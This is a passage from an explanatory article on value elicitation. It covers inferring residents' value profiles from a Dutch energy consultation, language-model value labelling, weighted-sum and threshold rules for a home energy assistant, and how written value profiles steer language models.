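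Motivations alone did nearly as well as the combined method. The researchers also chose to apply MO before MC because that order gave better results. If they compared the two orders on the same judges' answers, as seems likely, this choice could account for some of the combined method's small lead. The result is therefore good evidence that reading people's reasons helps estimate their profiles, but only weak evidence that adding their points improves the estimate.

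The two approaches would still give the municipality different rankings. On average, profiles based on motivations alone ranked leadership first. The combined method ranked cost-effectiveness and nature highest, with no significant difference between them, and placed leadership in the lower group with self-determination and cooperation. Profiles based on choices alone ranked leadership last, level with self-determination.

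Neither the choices nor the written reasons alone give a convincing rank for leadership. It ranks low by choices partly because the matrix connects it to only three policies. In the written reasons, about three-quarters of its mentions come from people explaining why they supported a policy called "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you". Some of them may have been describing the policy rather than naming what they valued most. Similarly, 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination concern the policy in which residents do it themselves.

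### What the test leaves open

The biggest weakness is that the judges were not the participants. Suppose a resident backed the municipality because he expected it to be cheap, but wrote that "someone has to take charge" because it sounded more public-spirited. The judges would probably rank leadership above cost, as would any method that gives priority to motivations, so the judges and the method would agree but both be wrong about him.

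The judges had also read the motivations, so they had the same evidence as the methods that did best. The result wasn't inevitable, because the judges saw the points too and could have given them more weight. But the test compares a program's reading of a text with a person's, so it can't check the assumption, taken from Scheffler, that the text is a good guide to the writer's values. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge Haidt's rival theory, but they treat valuing as a deliberative process because they want to support public participation and make its results more legitimate. They say they are not trying to model how individuals reach moral decisions.

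The researchers agree that asking the residents would be a better test. Siebert and colleagues imagine a program that tells a user that privacy seems to matter more to her than social recognition, and asks whether this is correct. A resident might accept a flattering profile too easily, so it would also help to check whether the profile predicts her choices in a later consultation on different policies. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, by other researchers, already uses the 876 estimated profiles, including their errors, to form group profiles.

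### Asking the most inconsistent people first

When a resident's choices and written motivations point to different values, the program may have misread the text, in which case the resident should correct the error. Or the resident may be inconsistent, and a conversation could help her reconsider her choices or explain them better. Liscio and colleagues wanted to find these residents quickly, because a municipality cannot talk to everyone and many residents would not want the extra work.

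They measured the conflict between a resident's choice ranking and motivation ranking with the *Kemeny distance*:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ − yⱼₖ|

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if the choice ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they tie. yⱼₖ is defined in the same way for the motivation ranking. A reversed pair adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that ties in only one of the rankings adds 1. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance can range from 0 to 20. Femke's two rankings are 12 apart; the survey average was 8.

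The researchers simulated the conversations instead of contacting residents. They trained RobBERT, a small language model for Dutch, to label the values in motivations, starting with the texts of 10 per cent of the participants available for training. In each round, they selected the 39 participants with the largest distances and gave the model the labels that human annotators had assigned to those participants' texts, as if the participants had supplied the labels themselves. For comparison, they also tried selecting participants at random and selecting the texts for which the model's predictions were least certain.

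Starting with the most inconsistent people brought no clear benefit. All three strategies improved the labels and profiles at about the same rate, and with roughly 30 per cent of the motivations they came close to a model trained on every motivation. This suggests that annotators could label about a third of such a survey and leave the rest to the model.

The distance measure may explain the disappointing result. If a resident's motivations mention none of the five values, all five tie in the motivation ranking. Compared with a choice ranking that has no ties, this gives a distance of 10, which is above average, even though the resident has not contradicted herself. The strategy did tend to select people who had written fewer motivations than average, and a model learns little from them. Counting only pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite order would avoid this problem, though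 the paper doesn't test it. The simulation also doesn't show whether talking with an inconsistent resident would help, because it included no real conversations.

### How well language models label values

The human annotators read all 3,229 motivations, which would be too much work in a national consultation. In *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio (2024) therefore treats labelling values in text as a separate step between identifying the relevant values and estimating how people rank them.

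With all the training data, RobBERT reached an *F1 score* of 0.64. This score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect model would score 1. Two English models scored about the same, 0.65, on a translation of the survey. When the researchers estimated profiles from RobBERT's labels instead of the annotators', the rankings differed by an average distance of 1.88, or about one reversed pair, but some residents' rankings changed much more.

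RobBERT is tiny by current standards, and newer language models can label texts without special training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), the study closest to the Dutch survey, analyses short answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. On a sample of the answers, the kappa was 0.49 between two people's labels and 0.55 between human and model labels. By this measure, the model was about as good a second reader as another person. However, one of the two people had seen the model's labels before finishing her own, which may have brought her labels closer to the model's.

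The model did less well without a list. When the researchers had it create its own categories as it read, the categories were useful at first but became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. People therefore still had to decide which values to look for.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts. For each text, a model had to name the most prominent of Schwartz's ten basic values and two alternatives. The "right" answer was the label on which two other language models had agreed, and the researchers had picked texts with especially high scores. On average, a model's first answer was right 68 per cent of the time, and the right value was among its three answers 89 per cent of the time. The best model's first answer was right 86 per cent of the time. Because of how the labels and texts were chosen,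 this doesn't show that the best model understood values better than the human labellers, even though two people who labelled the same text chose the same value only 62 per cent of the time.

The errors matter more for profiles than the averages do. About half of them involved neighbouring values in Schwartz's scheme, which are easy to confuse, and some went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 30 per cent of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to us), and one model did so 80 per cent of the time. The models made the opposite mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

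Random errors would tend to cancel out over thousands of residents, but errors in one direction would not, however many motivations were collected. If a model repeatedly classified "we villagers should set up our own energy company" as self-determination when the writer meant cooperation, the whole municipality would appear more individualistic than it is. A different model might make the opposite mistake, so the municipality's choice of model would affect its conclusions about its residents.

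Labelling is even harder when a text isn't written to justify anything. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) notes that people often express values only indirectly, and that their meaning may be clear only from the surrounding text. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) looked for 19 values in single sentences from English news articles and party manifestos. About half the sentences expressed none. The best model they trained averaged an F1 of only 0.31 across the values, and the best large model they used without training averaged 0.24. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers gave them no worked examples, so newer or better-instructed models may do considerably better.

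Yeste and Rosso also tested two common remedies. Giving a model the whole document helped the trained models but generally made the untrained ones worse. Adding short definitions and explanations of how neighbouring values differ helped both kinds a little. In the untrained model they studied more closely, the explanations helped only when they fit the sentence, and randomly chosen ones made almost no difference. A municipality that uses an untrained model could therefore benefit from writing down exactly how it distinguishes cooperation from self-determination.

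A labeller should also recognise whether a writer is for or against a value. The annotators in Súdwest-Fryslân marked only values that supported a choice, although a resident might back the market despite its effect on the landscape. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a two-step procedure that could make this distinction. One model finds the values in a text, and another decides whether the text endorses, discourages or merely discusses each of them. The procedure's kappa with human annotators was about 0.62, while two people reached 0.75 on whether a value was present.

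People can disagree about what a value means even when the same label is correct for all of them. Almost half of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for any other value. But some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to include unpopular views.

So far, there is little direct evidence that labels from language models produce accurate profiles of real people. *EAVIT* (2025) reports an encouraging result with simulated people. The researchers gave a language model 20 real people's answers to a values questionnaire, had it write opinions on 20 social topics as each person, and then largely recovered their values from the texts. But the model had written the texts from the same answers that the researchers were trying to recover. Real people leave things out, contradict themselves and sometimes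 write about one concern, such as turbines, when they are worried about another, such as money.

Yeste and Rosso discourage using value labels to profile individuals because errors could harm people, especially those with minority views. Liscio also doubts that AI alone can infer values accurately, but concludes that people should take an active part in the process. One way to decide when to involve them is to run several models and see where they disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labelling in general, found that experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60 per cent where the models disagreed. When models disagree about a resident's text, a municipality could ask her what she meant. This wouldn't catch a mistake that all the models share, so residents would still need to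 be able to see and correct their profiles.

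## How a profile chooses between a system's actions

The programs tested in Súdwest-Fryslân only ranked each resident's values. A municipality can consider such a ranking, but an energy assistant has to decide when to heat the house, so it needs a rule for choosing an action based on a profile.

The simplest rule is the *weighted sum*. Someone first scores every available action on every value, from 0 if the action does nothing for the value to 1 if it serves the value fully. The system multiplies each score by the weight that the profile gives to that value, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. If wᵥ is the weight of value v and sᵥ(a) is the score of action a on that value, the total is:

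T(a) = Σᵥ wᵥ × sᵥ(a)

### One evening in the shared house

On a cold evening, the assistant can heat the house now, wait for cheap power at four in the morning, or ask first. Suppose only one resident is home, so the assistant has only one profile to follow. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Comfort | Cost | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat now | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wait for cheap power | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
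| Ask first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If Ruth gives comfort a weight of 0.6, cost 0.3 and self-determination 0.1, heating immediately scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is more than either alternative. Tom gives most of his weight to cost, so under his profile the assistant waits. Ruth's brother, who is staying for the week, ranks the values in the same order as she does but weights them more evenly.

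| Profile (comfort, cost, self-determination) | Heat now | Wait | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | **0.65** | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Tom (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| Ruth's brother (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.555 | 0.535 | **0.665** |

The assistant heats the house for Ruth but asks her brother first. Compared with asking, heating now scores 0.3 higher on comfort but 0.3 lower on cost and 0.5 lower on self-determination. Heating therefore scores higher overall only if 0.3 times the comfort weight minus the cost weight, taken as a single difference, is more than 0.5 times the self-determination weight. These two products are 0.09 and 0.05 for Ruth, and 0.015 and 0.125 for her brother.

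A third person who also ranks comfort first, cost second and self-determination third, but with weights of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, would get the remaining action, waiting. So in this example, the ranking alone doesn't rule out any of the three actions.

A system that has only a ranking can calculate weights from it with a fixed formula. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which examines how language models prioritise a company's stakeholders, gives the last item in a ranking one point, the next one up two points and so on, then divides each item's points by the total. With three values, the weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Under these weights, asking Ruth first scores 0.63 and heating now scores 0.60, so the assistant would ask first, although Ruth's own weights favour heating now. The formula assumes that everyone with the same ranking cares about the values to the same degree.

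Even real weights can be too rough. If Ruth moved just 0.05 from comfort to self-determination, heating and asking would tie at 0.63.

### Asking people for weights

Conventional home energy systems already accept numerical weights, along with schedules and temperature settings. But residents don't naturally describe what they want in this way, as *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) points out. One solution is to ask people for comparisons and calculate the weights from their answers. Van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues (2019), in *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, did this for smart meters with the *best-worst method*, which Rezaei had developed earlier. Each person goes through these steps:

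1. Choose the most important and the least important value on a list.
2. Say how much more important the top value is than each of the others, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).
3. Say how much more important each value is than the bottom one, on the same scale.

A program then finds the weights that best fit these answers. Suppose Ruth says that comfort is twice as important as cost and six times as important as self-determination, and that cost is three times as important as self-determination. Weights of 0.6 for comfort, 0.3 for cost and 0.1 for self-determination fit her answers exactly. If she instead says that cost is five times as important as self-determination, no weights can fit all her answers. The program then chooses the weights that make the largest mismatch as small as possible, which are about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. The larger the remaining mismatch,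 the more inconsistent her answers are.

With nine values, the method takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 36.

Smart meters were a good subject because privacy objections had delayed their introduction in the Netherlands by several years. Van de Kaa and colleagues took lists of values from the research literature, checked them with three experts, and asked ten experts to compare the values. For acceptance by households, the average weights were:

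| Value | Weight |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.157 |
| Security and safety | 0.147 |
| Usability | 0.135 |
| Comfort | 0.127 |
| Trust | 0.111 |
| Autonomy | 0.104 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.092 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.080 |
| Distributive justice | 0.048 |

The experts put privacy first for political acceptance too, but cost-effectiveness first for market acceptance. Their answers were quite consistent, with an average mismatch of about 0.05.

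However, consistent answers can still be wrong. The researchers had asked the experts to imagine what the general public would think, rather than describe their own values. Three of the experts were doctoral students, and four worked or had worked for grid operators. The experts ranked the fair distribution of costs and benefits last, but a householder like Tom, whose complaint about the bill turned out to be mostly about fairness, might rank it near the top. Van de Kaa and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and doubt that one expert can represent a whole group. Their claim to have found the first "hard evidence" that privacy is important for acceptance is therefore too strong.

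The assistant's makers might still want to use such figures as default settings. If they kept only the weights for comfort, cost-effectiveness and autonomy and scaled them to total 1, the assistant would ask first, which would suit Ruth's brother but not Ruth or Tom.

The comparisons also leave out amounts. Tom may say that cost is three times as important as comfort without knowing whether waiting would save him three euros or thirty cents. Suppose it is thirty cents, and someone therefore gives the three actions nearly equal cost scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85. With Tom's weights unchanged, asking then scores highest, at 0.83, and waiting scores lowest, at 0.68. A weight is meaningful only if the person who gives it knows what the ends of each scale stand for. An interviewer could fix this by asking about specific changes, such as three euros a night against two degrees in the kitchen.

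### Thresholds, strict priority and redesign

A weighted sum lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. With Tom's profile, the assistant would leave the house cold for most of the night because the saving outweighs the loss of comfort. If the makers think nobody should have to put up with that, they can require a comfort score of at least 0.5. Waiting scores only 0.3, so the assistant rules it out before calculating any weighted sums. Of the two actions left, asking scores higher with Tom's weights, by 0.62 to 0.40.

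Van de Poel calls the use of minimum thresholds *satisficing*, which means looking for a design that is good enough on every value. Pure satisficing needs no weights. If the makers require at least 0.5 on all three values, asking is the only action that passes. At 0.6, no action passes, and at 0.2, all of them do, so the assistant still has to choose. Van de Kaa and colleagues therefore suggest setting thresholds first, for example where the law demands them, and then using weights to choose among the remaining options.

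With thresholds, a small difference in score can also change which action the assistant chooses. Under Tom's profile, waiting would win easily if it scored 0.50 for comfort, but at 0.49 the assistant could not consider it.

Under *strict priority*, the system picks the action that does best on the most important value and looks at the next value only to break ties. This rule needs only a ranking, so it could use the profiles from Súdwest-Fryslân as they are. But it lets any gain on the top value, however small, outweigh any loss on the others. If another plan scored 0.91 for comfort and 0 for everything else, the assistant would choose it for Ruth over heating now, which scores 0.9 for comfort. Strict priority is more reasonable when the top value is something like preventing a fire, though designers usually still need to say how small a risk they will disregard.

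Designers can also try to remove the conflict. Van de Poel's example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. He distinguishes two ways out. In *respecification*, designers look for another adequate interpretation of a value. For instance, if comfort means that Ruth is warm where she works, rather than that the whole kitchen is warm, a heated mat under her desk might be enough. In *innovation*, they develop a new option. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that moral conflicts can stimulate technical progress in this way, although people usually think of ethics as a constraint on it.

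Suppose the household buys a large hot-water tank, which stores heat from cheap night-time electricity for the following evening. If using the tank scores 0.8 for comfort, 0.8 for cost and 0.5 for self-determination, it ranks first under all three profiles.

| Rule | What it needs | Ruth | Tom | Ruth's brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights | Heat now | Wait | Ask |
| Comfort of at least 0.5, then weighted sum | A threshold and weights | Heat now | Ask | Ask |
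| At least 0.5 on every value | Thresholds | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Strict priority | A ranking | Heat now | Wait | Heat now |
| Weighted sum after adding a tank | Weights and a new option | Use the tank | Use the tank | Use the tank |

Redesign is the most attractive solution when it works, but the tank costs money and takes up space. Redesign is also mainly a task for designers. An assistant that must act this evening can only choose among its existing options, so it also needs one of the other rules.

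### Can one scale hold every value?

The weighted sum lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. With Ruth's weights, a gain of 0.1 in comfort makes up for a loss of 0.6 in self-determination. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its own weighted sum can be seen as "welfarist utilitarian", because it treats values as different sources of good and adds them together. Someone who thinks Ines has a *right* to control her own room wouldn't accept that enough savings for Tom could outweigh that right.

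One reason people may reject an exchange rate is that they consider the trade taboo. Suppose an advertising company offers the household money for the record of when Ines is in her room. She might find the offer insulting at any price, and a higher price might make it worse. Van de Kaa and colleagues concede that their method assumes people are willing to trade. They suggest that when people are unwilling, the value should limit which options are acceptable instead of being given a weight. The assistant would then never sell the record, and its makers wouldn't have to work out what Ines's privacy is worth.

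A harder problem is that two values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both. Philosophers distinguish this from a tie by slightly improving one option. Suppose Ines can't decide between full control of her room and saving 20 euros a month. If she valued the two exactly equally, she should choose the saving once it rises to 21 euros. If she still can't decide, she didn't value them equally, and no pair of precise weights describes her view.

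A defender of weights can reply that the assistant has to do something, and that people make such choices all the time. Ines lets the others turn down the heating in the hall to save money, so she evidently accepts some loss of control for some saving. But she can find certain trades acceptable without having a single exchange rate for all of them, and her choices in the hall may be a poor guide to what she would accept in her bedroom.

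Weights are therefore a reasonable approximation for everyday comparisons, such as one degree against fifty cents, and a poor one for rights and taboos. Thresholds suit those better, but they don't remove every trade-off. If the house must be warm enough for a newborn and Tom must be able to afford the bill, there may be nights when no action meets both requirements and someone has to decide which one to relax.

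When a person can give only a rough range for her weights, the assistant could calculate each action's total across that range. If the same action always comes out best, her uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. If the best action changes within the range, the assistant has a good reason to ask her.

### Who sets the scores?

The scores affect the result as much as the weights do. If someone raises the comfort score for asking from 0.6 to 0.7, perhaps because Ruth usually answers at once, the total for asking under her profile rises to 0.67, which is higher than the total for heating now. Ruth's profile hasn't changed, and she might never learn why the assistant has started sending her messages.

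Researchers who work on artificial agents call the link between options and values a *grounding* and keep it separate from the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* combines the grounding's scores in a weighted sum because the result is simple and easy to interpret. But a resident who can see her weights and not the scores can understand only part of the calculation.

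The makers also have to decide what to score. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for scoring either the options themselves, such as the routes a traveller could take, or their outcomes, such as the effects of a government policy. Outcomes are easier to measure. For example, a thermometer can record how warm the kitchen was, but the kitchen may reach 20 degrees whether or not the assistant asked Ines first. If the makers score only the temperature and the bill, they leave out whether she was asked, which is what she cares about most.

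Different people may also need different scores. Ruth feels the cold, so a house at 17 degrees might score 0.3 for comfort with her and 0.8 with Ines. If the makers use 0.3 for both and Ines keeps choosing to wait, a program that learns from her choices may give comfort too low a weight in her profile, because it has the wrong score for a house she already finds comfortable. That low weight would still apply in a heatwave, when she might be the one who suffers.

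Residents are the best judges of comfort, while a meter gives a better measure of cost. Scores for self-determination depend more on interpretation, so the makers should at least publish them and let residents dispute them.

### Testing a system that uses weights

In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses actions in the home according to a user's weights for curiosity, energy (physical vitality), safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote household scenarios, suggested ten actions for each and scored the actions on the relevant values, from −1 (strongly against the value) to +1 (strongly for it). Four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores. This left about 12,000 scenarios and 100,000 actions, which the researchers used to train and test a smaller network that scores new situations.

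Users rate each value from 0 to 1, and the ratings don't have to add up to 1. The system then exaggerates the differences between ratings, turning 0.7 into about 0.88 and 0.3 into about 0.12, because the researchers think people tend to give moderate ratings even when they feel strongly. Finally, it compares the actions in pairs on each value, weights the results by the adjusted ratings and ranks the actions by their average result against the others.

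To test the system, 40 people rated the six values and ranked the possible actions in 11 scenarios. The researchers compared these rankings with the system's and with those of several language models, which received the same ratings and two other people's answers as examples. Luo and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Similarity to the person's ranking | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
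| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the user's weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The drop in the last row is good evidence that the weights helped, but the similarity figures look better than they are. The measure compares the top action in both rankings, then the top two, and so on, and averages the share they have in common. Because both rankings contain the same actions, even a random order of five would score 60 per cent on average. The system's first choices are easier to interpret, and more than half of them were wrong.

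The comparison probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers told participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, which people may not do at home. They also tried different settings for one part of the formula and kept the one that best matched human choices. If those choices came from the same 40 people, some of the lead over GPT-5 could come from this tuning. More than half the participants were students, and newer language models might do better.

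The rule for combining values also affected the score. Comparing actions in pairs scored 73.2 per cent on the similarity measure, while multi-attribute utility theory, which includes the weighted sum, scored 67.1 per cent. Another established method scored 72.9 per cent, too close to pairwise comparison to say which is better. So the weighted sum, the simplest rule, may not be the best at predicting what people choose, although it is easier to explain to them.

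The formula also has a weakness that would not show up in the test. Part of an action's score depends on how closely the strength of its effect on a value matches the user's rating of that value, whether the effect is good or bad. A dangerous action therefore gains some points if the user cares a lot about safety. In the test, this part counted for 30 per cent of the score, too little to put a dangerous action ahead of a neutral one on safety. Above 50 per cent, the dangerous action would come out ahead, and Luo and colleagues suggest settings in that range for decisions that should depend strongly on personal preference. A minimum threshold for safety would prevent this.

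The network's scores are fairly rough. On new scenarios, they were within 0.2 of the dataset's scores about two-thirds of the time. On the assistant's shorter scale, from 0 to 1, the same margin would be 0.1, which is enough to change what the assistant does for Ruth.

*EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for home energy, does not use value weights. Its agent responds when an electricity network asks households to use less power for an hour. It turns the answers to a four-question questionnaire into preferences and planning rules, which it updates after each event. For each event, it proposes a plan for the heating or cooling, car charger and appliances, and explains it to the residents, who can accept it, ask for changes or refuse. If they refuse, the devices run as usual. A separate check blocks unsafe plans. Consent and safety therefore work like thresholds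 that no saving, however large, can override.

Wu and colleagues tested the agent on five simulated households in models of homes in Tianjin and Berlin, over seven days. Residents played by a language model accepted its plans more often than those of three conventional controllers and another agent. To check the simulation, the researchers collected 584 judgements from people who played the same roles. The simulated acceptance rates differed from the human ones by 5.3 percentage points on average, and both ranked the competing methods in the same order. However, these people were judging plans for imaginary homes and didn't have to live with the effects, such as a cold evening or repeated messages from the assistant.

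## How profiles written in words steer language models

Suppose the energy assistant runs on a language model, and Ines's written profile states that she wants her room left alone unless she is away for more than a day. Before each decision, the model receives the profile along with the weather forecast, electricity prices and any instructions from its makers. It then proposes an action or evaluates actions that another program has proposed.

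The profile's main advantage over weights is that Ines can read and correct it. If she comes home from a two-day course to a freezing bedroom, she can change "more than a day" to "more than a week". If her profile were three weights, she would have to guess which one to change.

The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate what the text will do. Anyone can work out by hand which action Ruth's weights favour, but to find out what one sentence of Ines's profile does, a tester has to run the model with and without it on many imaginary evenings and compare the results. Words for strength also lack the fixed effect of a numerical weight. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested instructions at four strengths, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Some models changed their answers a lot and others only a little, and the effect also depended on the value. When a model's answers already favoured a value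 such as security, they had little room to shift further towards it.

### Drawing a profile from past judgements

Few users will write a profile for every setting. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model write profiles from people's past ratings, such as whether they found a comment toxic. They then tested whether a second model could use a profile to predict the same person's other ratings. The procedure had four steps:

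1. The researchers split each person's ratings at random into two parts, with at least two ratings in each.
2. The first model, the *encoder*, read one part and wrote a short description of the values that might explain the ratings. The descriptions contained phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language".
3. The second model, the *decoder*, read the description and an item from the other part, and estimated the probability of each possible answer.
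4. The researchers compared these probabilities with the person's real answer.

The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half. They gave the encoder instructions but did not train it, partly to keep its descriptions understandable. Training both models together might have produced phrases that predicted ratings well but had lost their ordinary meaning.

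| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions from a US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| Prism | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions on UK issues | 259 | 3,100 |

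The researchers treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate rater, so only three of the four large datasets have real people as raters. The researchers consider the results for the two smallest datasets less reliable.

For comparison, they trained other decoders that received the person's demographic details, the raw ratings from the first part, or nothing about the person. They measured the *usable information* in each by how much it raised the probability of the real answers:

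I = average of log₂ (p₁ / p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that a decoder given information about the person assigns to their actual answer, and p₀ is the probability assigned by a decoder given no information about the person. Suppose that for a typical answer p₀ is 0.5, and p₁ is 0.7 with a profile and 0.8 with the raw ratings. The profile then provides log₂ (0.7 / 0.5) = 0.49 bits and the ratings provide log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68 bits, so the profile keeps 72 per cent of the information in the ratings.

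On each of the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest encoder, kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information. Profiles written by two smaller encoders helped on all of these except DICES. Demographic details generally added little, except on OpinionQA, where people's political affiliation predicted their answers so well that profiles did not beat demographics. Decoders that received both a profile and demographic details generally did best.

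Raw ratings therefore predict better than profiles, but they are harder to correct. Ines could read fifty of her past ratings and might still not see what the system had concluded from them. If she disagreed with a sentence in her profile, she could delete it.

Many people may not need a profile of their own. Assigning every rater to one of two profiles kept 60 per cent of the usable information on DICES and 51 per cent on OpinionQA. With eight profiles, the predictions were about as good as with individual ones. But shared profiles lost much more information for hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because people's reasons vary more there.

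### Checking that the words matter

A profile can predict well and still be hard for a person to control. The decoder might react to some incidental feature of the text, and editing a sentence would then have unexpected effects. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tested whether an observer could match profiles to predictions. One example asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. One profile stressed the collective good, and the other stressed individual liberty. One set of predictions gave "moral" 92 per cent, and the other gave "immoral" 94 per cent. The correct match paired "moral" with the liberty profile.

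The observer's accuracy ranged from 80 per cent for chatbot preferences to 96 per cent for hate speech, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the observer was Gemini, not a person, and for each question the researchers had picked the two profiles out of 100 whose predictions differed most. The test shows that large differences in wording have sensible effects, but Ines needs to know what happens when she changes a single phrase.

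The decoder's confidence was a good guide to how often it was right, so an assistant could use it to decide when to ask the user. Replacing people altogether with simulated raters would be riskier. The researchers used profiles to simulate groups of raters and predict which items real raters would disagree about. The simulated disagreement explained less than a fifth of the variation in real disagreement, though each item had only about five real raters.

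### Do ordinary models follow a profile?

Sorensen and colleagues trained their decoder to use profiles. Many assistants would instead pass the profile to an ordinary language model as an instruction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this approach with questionnaire results from 959 Americans. They scored each person on 19 values from Schwartz's theory and selected 152 people whose profiles differed as much as possible. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered some of them for each of the 152 people. It produced 20,064 answers with each method tested.

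Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the order of these ratings with the order in the person's profile. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. A third model scored the logic of the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
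| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile in words | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the values relevant to the request | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The relevant values, plus extra training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A shorter profile worked better than the full one, which gave all 19 values a label from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". To write the shorter one, a program scored each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplied this by the value's importance to the person, and named the two values with the highest results. It also named up to two relevant values that the person cared less about. The match was worse without this second list, so leaving out irrelevant values was not the only reason for the improvement.

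Human readers noticed less of a difference. When 51 people rated answers generated with and without the shorter text, their average rating for the two chosen values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Their ratings correlated moderately with the automatic ones, at 0.48. The profile has some effect, but a user might not recognise her own priorities in the advice.

The method's answers matched least well for people who put self-enhancement first, which in Schwartz's theory covers power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the cause is the model's training to be cautious and considerate. Someone who puts her career first and asks whether to accept a promotion abroad might therefore get advice weighted towards the family she would leave behind.

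Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, found that long profiles hurt performance even more in a different task. They gave six models a user's profile and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. The profiles contained about 200 statements based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and four preferences about style, such as short or long answers. With the full profile, the best model chose correctly less than 75 per cent of the time. With only the relevant statements, it did so over 99 per cent of the time. The second figure was bound to be high, because the researchers had kept only conversations that a strong model judged perfectly under those conditions. But the drop to below 75 per cent shows that models have trouble finding the relevant part of a long profile.

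When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted the user's preferred style, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points. If Ines's profile says she wants control of her room and likes short messages, such a model might choose a brief note saying it has turned her heating down rather than a longer one asking for permission.

Both studies suggest that an assistant should select the relevant parts of a profile for each decision, but the selection then needs checking too. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same program to judge relevance for everyone, and acknowledge that one situation can raise different values for different people. A program that classified a heating schedule as a matter of comfort and cost would never pass the model what Ines wrote about privacy.

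### Conflicts, pressure and unfamiliar topics

Models follow simpler instructions more reliably. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set one of Schwartz's ten basic values against another. One dilemma concerned a dam that would make a country powerful but damage the environment downstream. The models answered neutrally, then in the role of someone on each side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers expressed the value most strongly when the role favoured it and least when the role opposed it.

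The researchers also told two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to treat a single value as their supreme principle. That value ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was power, which the models otherwise ranked ninth and tenth. But few people have a supreme principle. Ruth puts comfort first but still cares about the bill, so following her profile means giving appropriate weight to both.

When the dilemmas required an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, all ten models gave more weight to security and less to pleasure. These prompts didn't include a personal profile, so the result doesn't show whether a profile would prevent the shift. Developers should at least test assistants in emergencies separately from everyday situations.

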